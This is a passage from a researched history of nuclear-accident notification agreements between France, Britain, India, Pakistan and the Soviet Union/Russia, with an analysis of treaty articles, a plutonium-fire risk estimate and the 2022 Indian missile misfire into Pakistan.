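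On 2 August 1976 the French and Soviet missions in New York jointly sent the text of the letters to the President of the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (1976), and it became document S/12161. By then the Council's five permanent members were also the five recognised nuclear powers, so the United States, Britain and China all received a copy. The UN's catalogue describes the letter only as transmitting the texts, and mentions no campaign for endorsements of the kind American officials had feared in 1973. Other governments could study the terms, and Britain was still doing so in November, when Hansard (1976) records a question about it. However, the letters contain no clause that would let other governments join.

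### The record since 1976

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, the Russian foreign ministry told foreign missions in Moscow that Russia would continue to carry out the Soviet Union's international agreements. This general declaration would cover the 1976 letters unless France and Russia agreed otherwise. The letters have no clause that suspends them when relations break down, so Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not by itself end the duty to notify. It remains to be established whether France or Russia has invoked the agreement since then.

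Neither side is known to have sent a notice under the agreement. General web searches in English, French and Russian for its title, its date and the two ministers' names turn up the text, the United Nations record and questions in the British parliament, but no report of a notice.

A French notice could easily have stayed secret. Pelopidas notes that researchers in Britain and the United States can ask their governments to release documents, and have gradually built up a record of nuclear mishaps. He finds no equivalent right in France, and a law of February 2008 lets the government keep papers on the production and handling of nuclear weapons classified permanently. Philippon's admission is unusual because much of what historians know comes from the memoirs of officials who had a professional duty to protect the force's reputation.

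Most of the public detail about the best-documented French incident of recent decades came from Britain. On the night of 3–4 February 2009, the submarine *Le Triomphant*, which carried 16 ballistic missiles, collided underwater with the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* in the Atlantic. According to the British account, released through a freedom of information request, the two touched at very low speed and nuclear safety was never compromised. If so, no weapon could have exploded, and France had no obligation to Moscow under clause 2. France had no accident agreement with Britain.

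France first said, on 6 February, that *Le Triomphant* had hit a submerged object, "probably a container". It later acknowledged that the object was another nuclear-armed submarine. Pelopidas takes the episode as a sign that the public record understates such incidents, whether through honest mistakes or cover-ups. The episode also shows a problem with any duty to notify "immediately", because a government that reports within minutes will sometimes get the facts wrong, and its rival must then decide whether to believe the correction.

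## The British–Soviet agreement of 1977

Britain had more to settle than France before it could make an agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents. De Gaulle had made American forces leave France, so every nuclear weapon there was French. In Britain, the United States kept nuclear weapons at American air bases, so an accident at a base in Suffolk might involve a weapon that the British government did not own. British troops in West Germany also trained to use American warheads that they could not fire without American consent. Britain's own main nuclear force was four submarines carrying Polaris missiles bought from the United States.

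Britain and the Soviet Union already had a channel for warnings. In the *Agreement concerning the Establishment of a Direct Communication Link* (UK Treaty Series, 1967), they agreed on 25 August 1967 to link the prime minister's residence in London with the Kremlin by teleprinter, a machine that types out messages sent from a distance. The agreement took effect the same day. As in the French case, the link was ten years old when the two governments agreed to report nuclear accidents.

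### Frank Allaun's questions

Frank Allaun, the Labour MP for Salford East and a long-standing campaigner against nuclear weapons, first raised the idea on 8 July 1976. Hansard records him asking whether Britain would copy "the agreement between France and the USSR". The French and Soviet foreign ministers did not conclude that agreement until eight days later, so Roy Hattersley, the minister of state at the Foreign Office, promised only to study it once it existed. When Allaun asked again after the French signing, Hattersley replied only "I am studying this matter" (Hansard, *Nuclear Warfare*).

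By the autumn David Owen had replaced Hattersley. In November, Hansard shows, Owen said he would inform Allaun when the government had finished considering "an initiative of this kind". Allaun then asked the Ministry of Defence. In January the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, said he had nothing to add to Owen's reply, according to Hansard (1977). Hansard also records that Mulley's deputy, John Gilbert, referred Allaun back to Mulley's reply in March and added nothing to it.

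On 22 March Allaun asked why it was taking so long. He mistakenly described both the American and the French agreements as six months old, when the American one had been in force for more than five years. Mulley's answer, recorded in Hansard, was the fullest that any minister gave him. Mulley said that the implications of a treaty on preventing accidental nuclear war needed "the fullest consideration by all those concerned", and that this took time.

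He did not name those concerned. They must have included the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, since Allaun had been sent back and forth between the two. The United States is another obvious candidate. It had supplied Britain's missiles and owned many of the weapons on British soil, and in 1973 its State Department had been preparing to discourage Britain from joining Nixon and Brezhnev's agreement. But the United States had left France free to make its own accident agreement, and could hardly have refused Britain the same freedom.

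It is not yet known whether London consulted Washington, or what British officials argued about among themselves. Mulley's phrase fits a consultation with the Americans and a slow argument within Whitehall equally well. The Foreign Office and defence files for 1976 and 1977 are the most likely place to find the answers.

By the time of Mulley's answer, Owen, the junior minister who had put Allaun off in November, had become foreign secretary. He succeeded Anthony Crosland, who had died in February, and now ran the department that would negotiate any agreement. Owen went to Moscow in October 1977, and the University of Liverpool's *File of news cuttings* (1977), which is among his papers, covers both the visit and the signing of the agreement.

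The answers show that the government was considering an agreement from the summer of 1976 and that Allaun kept asking about it. They don't show whether his questions influenced the decision or which government made the first approach. Owen and Mulley both spoke of an "initiative", which suggests that they expected Britain to propose the agreement. But the Soviet Union had been seeking British endorsement of its nuclear diplomacy since at least 1973 and may have needed no prompting.

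The timing also suited both sides. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests that year. According to the chronology in SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1978), Gromyko told the United Nations on 27 September that the Soviet Union would suspend underground tests for a time if Britain and the United States agreed. The accident agreement was much easier to conclude because it did not restrict any weapons programme. The day after the signing, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group met in Italy and discussed enhanced-radiation weapons (neutron bombs) as part of modernising its nuclear forces in Europe.

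Parliament had little say in the agreement. Under a custom dating from the 1920s, British governments laid a treaty before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying it. This agreement needed no ratification because, as SIPRI notes, it entered into force on the day it was signed. The government published it the following year as command paper Cmnd. 7072 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement on the prevention of Accidental Nuclear War*, 1978), so MPs could read the terms only after Britain was bound by them. In January 1978 ministers listed it among Britain's arms control commitments, alongside the treaties on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1978).

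### What the two governments agreed to

The British–Soviet agreement is a signed treaty divided into articles, unlike the French exchange of letters that had served as a precedent. Its title is also closer to the American one, since both refer to nuclear war, while the French letters concern the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the title does not settle whether Britain had to report an accident that merely threatened to spread contamination.

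In December 1982 Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told the Commons that Britain, France and the United States each had agreements with Moscow on "reciprocal procedures for the notification of accidental release of a nuclear weapon". He added that the procedures involved the hotline (Hansard, 1982).

"Accidental release" is a loose description. It plainly covers a missile fired by mistake, but is a worse fit for a bomb that burns in a crashed aircraft, the kind of accident that had happened most often. Blaker took the phrase from the question he was answering, so he probably did not choose it to mark the limits of the duty. The treaty text in Cmnd. 7072 is the authority on the exact trigger and threshold.

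Another defence minister, John Stanley, gave a more careful answer in July 1984. In Hansard (1984) he said that Britain had reliable means of communicating with other states, including the hotline to Moscow, and could use them after "any occurrence which might be open to misinterpretation". He added that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with the Soviet Union.

Stanley thus treated the hotline as the main safeguard and the agreement as an addition to it. This modest view of the agreement is probably fair. The agreement made a sensible use of the hotline obligatory, and it helped Soviet officials to expect a message and understand what kind of message it was. Stanley had been asked about every country with nuclear weapons, but he mentioned no accident agreement with the United States, France or China because Britain had none. He was evidently content to rely on ordinary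 communications with all three.

In 1990, the two governments signed a separate agreement on accidents at nuclear power stations, the *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (UK Treaty Series, 1990).

### "Regularly tested"

Two days before Blaker's 1982 answer, tens of thousands of women surrounded the base at Greenham Common, in Berkshire, to protest against NATO's plan to station American cruise missiles there from 1983. Blaker was answering Michael McNair-Wilson, the local MP, who told the Commons that Novosti, a Soviet press agency, had threatened instant retaliation if one of the new missiles were fired at the Soviet Union by accident. McNair-Wilson asked what would happen if a Soviet SS-20 missile were accidentally fired west.

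Blaker replied that the governments had agreed "elaborate procedures". When another MP, Stan Newens, suggested that the Greenham women were right to worry about accidents, Blaker said the arrangements were very effective and "regularly tested".

Blaker's statement is the best public evidence that anyone kept the system in working order, but it is limited. He was speaking of the American, British and French arrangements together, so he did not specifically confirm tests between London and Moscow, and he did not explain what the tests involved. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged routine messages around the clock to check that the line worked, and the British tests were probably similar. Such a test would reveal a broken cable, but not whether a duty officer could recognise an accident that Moscow needed to know about, or how long a prime minister would take to approve the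 message.

The cruise missiles also raise the problem of American weapons in Britain again. If one had been launched by mistake from Greenham Common, the United States would have had to notify the Soviet Union under the 1971 agreement. It is less clear that Britain would have had to do so too, but Soviet leaders would surely have expected to hear from London, and the British and American messages would have had to match. Blaker did not discuss this, and nobody pressed him on it.

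Neither he nor Stanley mentioned an actual accident notice. That is only weak evidence that Britain never sent or received one, because the MPs had asked what procedures existed, not whether anyone had used them. A minister could answer truthfully without revealing a notice that the two governments wanted to keep private.

### The 1987 fax line

The strongest evidence that Britain and the Soviet Union maintained their hotline is a treaty signed in Moscow on 31 March 1987. In the *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (UK Treaty Series, 1987), the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to replace the teleprinter with an encrypted fax link running over satellite and cable. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1984 to add fax to their own hotline.

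A fax machine sends a picture of a page, so it can carry a map or a diagram as well as words. This could help after an accident, because a chart showing where a missile was heading or where an aircraft had come down is quicker to understand than a typed list of coordinates and harder to mistranslate.

Most of the 1987 agreement deals with practical matters. Each government was to name agencies to choose the equipment, write the operating rules and keep the line running. Technical experts from both sides would meet and record their decisions. Each side paid for its own equipment and for the line within its borders, and they split the cost of the international section equally. The experts were to set up the new link "in the shortest possible time", with no fixed deadline. The old teleprinter would close only after the fax was working.

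The British government would send its messages in English and the Soviet government in Russian. The sender therefore loses no time on translation and cannot distort its own message by translating it badly. But the receiving government needs a translator available at all hours, and has to translate the message during an emergency.

If a British submarine had accidentally launched a missile in the late 1980s, the captain would have had to radio naval headquarters, which would have alerted Downing Street. Officials there would have drafted a message, obtained approval and faxed it to the Kremlin, where someone would have translated it and found the Soviet leader. The missile might have arrived in only fifteen or twenty minutes. A faster machine would have helped, but the steps carried out by people at each end would have taken most of that time, and the 1987 agreement could do little to shorten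 them.

In the preamble to the hotline agreement, the two governments took into account "the obligations set out in Article I" of the 1977 accident agreement. The first article of both the American and the French agreements is a promise to maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and Article I of the British agreement is probably equivalent. If so, Britain and the Soviet Union counted a good hotline among the safeguards they had promised to maintain. This reading is sensible because a government that cannot explain an accident has not fully guarded against its consequences.

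The reference also shows that both governments still regarded the 1977 obligations as binding nearly ten years later, despite the poor relations of the early 1980s. It doesn't show that either had ever reported an accident. The preamble mentions "positive experience" of operating the existing link, but this could mean only test messages and greetings between leaders. The two sides had maintained the link and thought it worth paying to improve.

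### After the Soviet Union

British governments listed the 1977 agreement for as long as the Soviet Union existed. Hansard's *Soviet Union Treaties and Agreements* includes it in a catalogue of treaties signed since 1955, though such a catalogue could include an agreement long after it fell out of use. A January 1988 list in Hansard (1988) is better evidence that the agreement was still in use. It names both the accident agreement and the 1967 hotline, and it seems to describe arrangements still in operation, because it notes which agreements the two sides had recently renewed.

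The agreement's status after 1991 is much less certain. Russia's 1992 promise to carry out Soviet treaties would cover the 1977 agreement and the hotline agreements by default. In Britain's online treaty records, the UK Treaty Series entry for the accident agreement lists no parties or dates, and the entry for the 1967 hotline still lists the Soviet Union as the other party. Neither entry mentions a termination, but records this incomplete could easily omit one.

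It is also unclear whether the London–Moscow line survived the 1990s, and whether it has worked since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The 1987 agreement has no end date and no clause on withdrawal or suspension, so nothing in its text would have closed the line when relations collapsed. The line could still have failed, because a fax link from the 1980s has to be repaired and eventually replaced, and under the 1987 terms this requires technicians from both countries to meet. The promise to report an accident needs no such upkeep and binds both governments even if it goes unused for decades. If the technicians stopped meeting, Britain could still be obliged to warn Moscow immediately but have to find another way to do so.

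## The India–Pakistan agreement of 2007

India and Pakistan became open nuclear rivals in May 1998, when both tested nuclear weapons. Unlike the three pairs that already had accident agreements, they share a land border, which a missile could cross within minutes and smoke from a burning warhead could cross within hours.

On 21 February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, signed a declaration in Lahore in which they promised immediate steps to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their foreign secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each foreign ministry, signed a more detailed memorandum the same day. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Lahore Declaration* (1999) reprints both. In the memorandum, each side agreed to notify the other immediately of "any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that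 could create a risk of nuclear war between them, or of fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides".

The memorandum's list of incidents is almost the same as the one in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement, so the drafters had probably read that agreement. But they left out the condition that an incident must involve a possible nuclear detonation, and added fallout. The memorandum could therefore cover a warhead that burned without exploding. It committed the two sides to find a channel for the message but did not name one.

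Experts were supposed to meet before the middle of 1999 to work out the details. By then the two armies were fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir. In 2001–02 they faced each other across the border for months after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), these crises prolonged a stalemate in nuclear talks. The talks resumed in 2004 as part of a wider peace process.

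### From the first draft to the signing

India and Pakistan agreed on a communication channel before they agreed to report nuclear accidents. *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks* (Kohlmeier 2004) reports that in June 2004 they agreed to set up a secure hotline between their foreign ministries. A hotline between their militaries already existed and had helped to calm violence in Kashmir.

India gave Pakistan a draft accident agreement at talks in New Delhi on 5–6 August 2005, according to *Agreement on Ballistic Missile Tests Between India and Pakistan* (2005), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The two sides first discussed the draft in Islamabad on 25–26 April 2006. The foreign secretaries' hotline was working by then, according to the Lok Sabha's *CBMs Between India and Pakistan* (2006). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed an official from the Strategic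 Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, among the Pakistani negotiators, so the organisation that would have to report an accident helped write the rules.

K.C. Singh, who led the Indian delegation, told reporters that India would never use nuclear weapons first and that the danger "may be from an accident". He presented the agreement tactfully, without accusing anyone, but he also reminded listeners that Pakistan had made no such promise. His Pakistani counterpart, Tariq Osman Hyder, called the progress "quite rapid" and expected to finish in July (Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of 'accidental' nuclear war* (2006)).

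The subject of the agreement narrowed during the talks. A statement to the Parliament of India gives the working title in early 2006 as "Reducing Risk of Nuclear Accidents or Unauthorised Use of Nuclear Weapons". The final title mentions only accidents, and none of the articles mentions unauthorised use. The public record does not explain the change. One possible reason is that planning for unauthorised use means admitting that one of your own officers might seize a weapon. Pakistan was especially sensitive about its nuclear controls after the 2004 exposure of A.Q. Khan, a senior scientist whose network had sold nuclear technology abroad. But India may have had similar objections.

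India postponed the July meeting after bombs on commuter trains in Mumbai killed more than 180 people on 11 July. Officials initialled the text in New Delhi in mid-November, according to South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Joint Press Statement, India-Pakistan Foreign Secretary Talks November 14-15, 2006* (2006). India's Cabinet Committee on Security approved the signing on 18 January 2007 (Rediff's *India, Pak to sign pact to reduce N-risk* (2007)).

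On the night of 18 February, firebombs on the Samjhauta Express, a train between India and Pakistan, killed 68 people, most of them Pakistanis. Pakistan's foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, went to New Delhi anyway, and Singh and Hyder signed the agreement there on 21 February. *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal* (Suhrawardy, 2007) quotes the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, as saying that holding the meeting on schedule reaffirmed both countries' commitment to dialogue. Mukherjee ruled out a joint investigation of the bombing but promised to share information with Pakistan. The accident agreement likewise requires the two governments to inform each other but not to work together.

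### The eight articles

India's Ministry of External Affairs provides the official text, *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*. Its preamble recalls the Lahore memorandum and notes that both countries already have command arrangements to guard against accidents.

Article 1, like its 1971 counterpart, requires each side to maintain and improve these measures "as it deems necessary". *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* (Mishra and Ahmed, 2014) describes the measures as far as public sources allow. It reports that both countries stored their warheads in pieces, with the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon and from the missile. Samar Mubarakmand, who led Pakistan's 1998 test team, said that Pakistan kept the parts at three or four sites.

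Storing nuclear weapons in separate parts makes an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely, but in a crisis soldiers would have to assemble them under great pressure. It is impractical at sea, because a submarine on patrol must carry complete weapons to be able to fire them. India announced the first deterrent patrol by its missile submarine, *Arihant*, in 2018.

Article 2 requires a government to report an accident only if it meets two conditions. Under the opening paragraph, the accident must create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries, or a risk of fallout with adverse consequences for both. Under the closing paragraph, it must also be one that may cause a release across the border "that could be of radiological safety significance", or that may have security implications for the other side. The wording about releases comes from the 1986 international convention on nuclear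 accidents.

The closing paragraph excludes less than it seems to, mainly fallout too thin to affect anyone's health. An accident that risks nuclear war is still covered because it always has security implications, and fallout that harms people in both countries is covered because it has crossed the border. But the paragraph also gives a reluctant official another reason to stay silent.

The closing paragraph does not seem to add anything to the duty either. If Pakistan lost a warhead in a river, with no leak and no apparent risk of war, India would certainly see security implications, but Pakistan would have no duty to report the accident because it would not satisfy the opening paragraph. A lawyer could argue that the closing paragraph defines a reportable accident on its own, but the word "only" makes this argument hard to sustain because it suggests that the drafters meant to narrow the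 duty.

The phrase "for both sides" is also awkward because, read literally, it excludes an accident whose fallout all blows into the neighbouring country, which is when the neighbour most needs a warning. The drafters surely didn't intend this. They seem to have copied the phrase from the Lahore memorandum.

Article 2 covers "any accident relating to nuclear weapons", whereas that memorandum covers "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained" incidents. If a Pakistani officer deliberately fired a missile without orders, the memorandum would require Pakistan to report it, but Article 2 might not. The two countries can still fall back on the memorandum, but a memorandum of understanding is often only a political promise, and they could disagree about whether this one is binding.

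Article 2 also requires the country where the accident happens, or whose weapon is involved, to take immediate measures to minimise the radiological consequences. These might include putting out any fire, moving people out of its smoke and spraying the ground to stop the wind lifting the dust again. The duty protects the responsible country's own citizens as well as its neighbour's.

Article 3 requires each side, after an accident of this kind, to act so as to reduce the chance that the other misinterprets its actions. If the accident is likely to affect the other country, the responsible government must also send "relevant information" without delay, but the text does not specify what counts as relevant.

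Article 4 names two hotlines for urgent messages, one between the foreign secretaries and one between the Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the army officers who oversee operations in each country. The governments may agree on another link, or use ordinary diplomatic channels if the situation is less urgent. Either side can use the hotlines to request information, although the other has no explicit duty to answer.

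The American, French and British hotlines to Moscow connected heads of government, whereas the India–Pakistan hotlines connect officials: the foreign secretaries and the directors general of military operations (DGMOs). A DGMO can probably be reached sooner than a prime minister, and the army hotline has the advantage of regular use. But neither the foreign secretary nor the DGMO controls nuclear weapons, so someone else has to tell them about an accident before they can report it.

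Article 5 forbids either government to share information it receives under the agreement with a third party without the other's consent, unless the information concerns the environment, public health or safety. This makes it easier for India to tell Pakistan things India would not want China to learn. The exception is wide, since most facts about a radioactive leak concern health. It would probably let Pakistan warn Afghanistan about a radioactive cloud, but not describe the design of a damaged Indian warhead.

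Article 6 leaves the two countries' rights and duties under other international agreements unchanged. Article 7 allows, but does not require, consultations on how the agreement is working and on amendments. The Stimson Center found that the agreement had no mechanism for monitoring or reviewing its implementation.

Article 8 gives the agreement a term of five years. It lapses unless both governments agree to extend it, which they can do for five years at a time. Either can withdraw on six months' written notice. They extended it in 2012 and 2017, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*, 2017).

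Because the agreement must be renewed every five years, either government can let it lapse without denouncing it. This is a weakness for two countries that often stop talking. But renewal also requires officials in both capitals to review the agreement and confirm that they still want it, which an agreement of unlimited duration would not.

### A transporter burns 40 kilometres from the border

Suppose an Indian lorry carrying a complete plutonium warhead catches fire 40 kilometres from Pakistan and burns for an hour. There is no nuclear explosion, and the conventional explosive around the core doesn't detonate either.

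India's duties depend partly on how much plutonium escapes. Harvey, Peters and colleagues (1998), in *Consequence Modeling for Nuclear Weapons Probabilistic Cost/Benefit Analyses of Safety Retrofits*, estimated this for American weapons. They assumed that a warhead contains 10 kilograms of plutonium, the upper end of the likely range. They also assumed that a fuel fire lifts 2 per cent of it into the air, but that only 0.05 per cent of the total, or 5 grams, is fine enough for people to breathe in. If the conventional explosive detonates, 20 per cent of the total is fine enough, or 2 kilograms, which is 400 times as much as in a fire.

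Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Hazard from Plutonium Dispersal by Nuclear-warhead Accidents*, provide a simple model for turning such figures into a health risk. It treats the smoke as a wedge that widens as it travels downwind and mixes evenly up to a fixed height. The amount a person inhales is

*I = Qb / (θrHu)*

where *Q* is the amount of plutonium still in the air, *b* the person's breathing rate, *θ* the angle of the wedge, *r* the distance from the fire, *H* the height of the mixed layer and *u* the wind speed. Fetter and von Hippel estimate 3 to 12 cancer deaths for every milligram that people inhale. For average conditions they use an angle of 0.2 radians, a height of 1,000 metres and a wind of 2 metres per second, with some of the plutonium settling on the way.

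With these values and a wind blowing towards Pakistan, someone standing at the border would inhale less than a ten-millionth of a milligram. The added risk of a fatal cancer would be at most about one in a million. If the conventional explosive detonated, the risk would be between one and four in 10,000.

These figures are rough, and Indian warheads may differ from American ones, but the figures suggest that the fire alone would do little harm in Pakistan. *Risks and consequences of nuclear weapons accidents in South Asia* (Mian, Ramana and Rajaraman, 2000) used the same model to estimate 200 to 800 cancer deaths from an accident at a base some distance from a medium-sized city, and about 5,000 from one in or near a large city. That many deaths would require a release far larger than 5 grams.

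Once the fire is out, India could reasonably say that the smoke had no radiological safety significance for Pakistan and that Article 2 did not apply. But while the lorry is burning, nobody knows whether the explosive will detonate. Article 2 covers accidents that "could create the risk" of fallout, so the case for notifying Pakistan is strongest in the first hour, when Indian officials know least. A prompt message would also give Pakistan time to tell people to stay indoors, since smoke moving at 2 metres per second would take about five and a half hours to reach the border.

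If the wind is blowing away from Pakistan, India's duty to report the fire depends on the risk of war. That risk is slight in a quiet month. In a crisis, however, Pakistani intelligence might detect a nuclear convoy near the border and troops rushing towards it, and conclude that India was preparing to strike. India would then have to report the fire even if no smoke crossed the border. The report would reveal that India had moved a complete warhead close to Pakistan, which is what it would most want to hide in a crisis.

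The Indian government makes all of these judgements, and the agreement does not specify who in the government is responsible. Mishra and Ahmed describe a nuclear weapons safety authority that answers directly to India's Nuclear Command Authority, under the prime minister. News of the fire would probably go up that chain before it reached the foreign secretary or the DGMO. One of them would then call their Pakistani counterpart, who would have to alert the Strategic Plans Division and the agencies that handle radiation emergencies. The agreement does not require a call on both hotlines.

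If Article 2 applies, Article 3 does too, and India would have to explain any action that Pakistan might misread, such as sending helicopters towards the border to measure radiation. It would also have to send details if the smoke was likely to affect Pakistan. Otherwise, neither article applies and India need not say anything. It would still have to maintain its safeguards under Article 1, but it alone would decide whether the fire showed that its convoys needed better protection.

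### The Sandia study

The description of Indian and Pakistani safeguards comes from the most detailed public study of the agreement, which Sitakanta Mishra and Mansoor Ahmed published in April 2014. Mishra worked at a defence research centre in New Delhi, and Ahmed taught at a university in Islamabad. They wrote the study as visiting scholars at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had no access to secret material and found no public information on how the two governments were carrying out the agreement.

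The most basic gap they found is that the agreement does not define an accident. As a starting point, they quote the US Department of Defense's definition, which includes the burning of a weapon, radioactive contamination, and the theft or loss of a weapon or one of its radioactive components. The burning lorry and the warhead in the river would both plainly count, but a definition alone would not oblige Pakistan to report the warhead, because the thresholds in Article 2 would still apply.

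They also found that Articles 2 and 3 leave four practical questions open: which channel to use, which agency to notify, what information to send, and whether the two countries should respond separately or together. Article 4 partly answers the first question by naming the hotlines. The other three matter more in the lorry example. A DGMO who hears that a warhead is on fire needs to know what to ask next, and may have no training in radiation.

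Mishra and Ahmed therefore suggest attaching a nuclear scientist or disaster expert to each hotline office. For the content of messages, they point to the list in the 1986 convention, which includes the time, place and nature of an accident, its cause and its likely development. These are probably their best proposals, because they cost little and require neither side to reveal anything about its weapons in advance.

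In 2012, according to the Stimson Center, Pakistan proposed an agreement on early notification of nuclear emergencies, along with exchanges of information on nuclear safety. India replied that existing international conventions made separate arrangements between the two countries unnecessary. The 2007 agreement therefore still does not cover accidents at civilian nuclear plants.

Mishra and Ahmed also propose that each country have a single agency to receive and analyse reports, with a dedicated link between the two. They acknowledge that a government could more easily cut off all nuclear information if it went through one office. Keeping the foreign secretaries' and DGMOs' hotlines as alternatives would reduce that risk.

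Most of their other proposals involve cooperation before an accident. Retired officials, scientists and journalists from both countries would first discuss the agreement unofficially. Research centres would then study accidents in other countries, where neither side has secrets to protect, and might later examine weak points in South Asia. Specialists would model how plutonium spreads in the wind, train medical staff together and perhaps observe American accident exercises.

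Mishra and Ahmed nominate the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in India and the emergency centre of Pakistan's civilian nuclear regulator for the joint studies. The Pakistani choice avoids sensitive subjects, but the Strategic Plans Division, not the civilian regulator, manages the weapons, so the experts who got to know their Indian colleagues might be the last to hear about a real accident. Mishra and Ahmed partly address this by proposing that the agencies that receive reports include defence staff.

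They concede that some of their ideas may be unacceptable to both governments, and call joint work on aerial surveys and plume modelling unrealistic for now. They also recommend talks on cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so the other side can't be sure which is coming. The two countries' 2005 agreement on announcing missile tests covers only ballistic missiles. Pakistan had proposed including cruise missiles a few years before the study, but the two governments had not agreed to do so.

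## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, and it crashed in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and hurt nobody. The accident is the closest the India–Pakistan accident agreement has come to a public test. Eight years earlier, Mishra and Ahmed had wanted the two governments to discuss this class of missile.

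### The flight

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the missile's flight from official statements. According to the Pakistani air force, its radar picked up a fast object at 18:43:43 Pakistani time, 104 kilometres inside India, near Sirsa. The object flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned north-west and crossed the border at 18:46:45. It came down near Mian Channu at 18:50:29, having flown 124 kilometres over Pakistan. Pakistani officers therefore watched it for three minutes before it reached the border and less than four minutes afterwards.

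Indian officials disputed the start of this account, saying the missile took off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first saw it. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely because it knows of a BrahMos base near Ambala but none near Sirsa. At top speed, the missile would cover those 175 kilometres in about three and a half minutes, so Pakistani radar may have missed a third of the flight.

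The crew could not stop the missile after launch because BrahMos apparently has no self-destruct mechanism. Indian defence sources said it followed the path it would have taken in a war, but that "certain factors" kept any target out of danger. This may mean that the crew had loaded the turning points of a wartime route without choosing a target at the end. Pakistani officers said they did not try to shoot the missile down because their peacetime rules differ from those for war. India had issued no warning to pilots, and several airliners passed close to the flight path.

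No government could realistically have drafted, approved and delivered a warning in the ten minutes or so before impact. India could only have explained the missile afterwards, in a message sent while Pakistan was deciding how to respond.

### Two days without a call

India could have sent such a message on either of the hotlines named in the 2007 agreement. The army line was working, and the DGMOs had used it in February 2021 to renew the ceasefire in Kashmir. Pakistani officials said India did not use its military hotlines after the launch. The Stimson Center adds that the Indian foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart. India has not published its messages to Pakistan, so some private contact is possible.

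Pakistan's military announced the incident at a press conference on 10 March. The next day, the Pakistani foreign ministry summoned India's chargé d'affaires, the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad, according to The Wire's *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan* (2022). The Indian defence ministry acknowledged the launch only after that. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reports that the ministry's three-paragraph statement blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable".

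Meanwhile, Pakistan had to act on its own reading of events. An Indian newspaper cited by the Federation of American Scientists reported that Pakistan's air defence centre grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March, almost three days after India's explanation. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes later reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. If those reports are right, Pakistan held back more because the missile landed harmlessly than because of anything India told it.

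In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggests two reasons for India's silence. India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the wreckage, which could reveal military secrets. Or Indian officers may not have known where the missile had gone. India's defence minister told parliament on 15 March that "it was later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan, but did not say how much later. Not knowing could excuse India's silence for a day at most, because Pakistan then described the flight on television. Even on the first evening, the air force presumably knew that it had lost a missile somewhere near the border, and could have told Pakistan so.

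On 12 March Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and put seven questions to India, which Dawn's *Pakistan demands joint probe into Indian missile fiasco* (2022) lists. Among other things, Pakistan asked what type of missile had landed, why it had turned towards Pakistan, and whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also asked why India had waited for Pakistan to announce the incident, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. The US State Department said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident.

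Alberque and colleagues, who interviewed senior officials in both capitals between 2022 and 2025, report that some Pakistani leaders still regard the launch as a deliberate provocation or test. A call on the first evening might not have persuaded them otherwise, but the delay gave them a reason for suspicion beyond the accident itself.

### What the Indian inquiry found

India's explanation changed several times. As Clary noted in War on the Rocks, the defence ministry first spoke of routine maintenance, then the minister mentioned maintenance and inspection, and a large Indian newspaper reported a simulation exercise gone wrong. Officials also began to blame human error instead of a malfunction. Investigators may simply have found that human error was the cause. But India also had a commercial reason to blame the crew, because in January it had signed a contract worth about $375 million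 to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines.

On 23 August 2022 India's air force announced that the government had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Pakistan refused to consider the matter closed and again asked for a joint investigation, which never took place.

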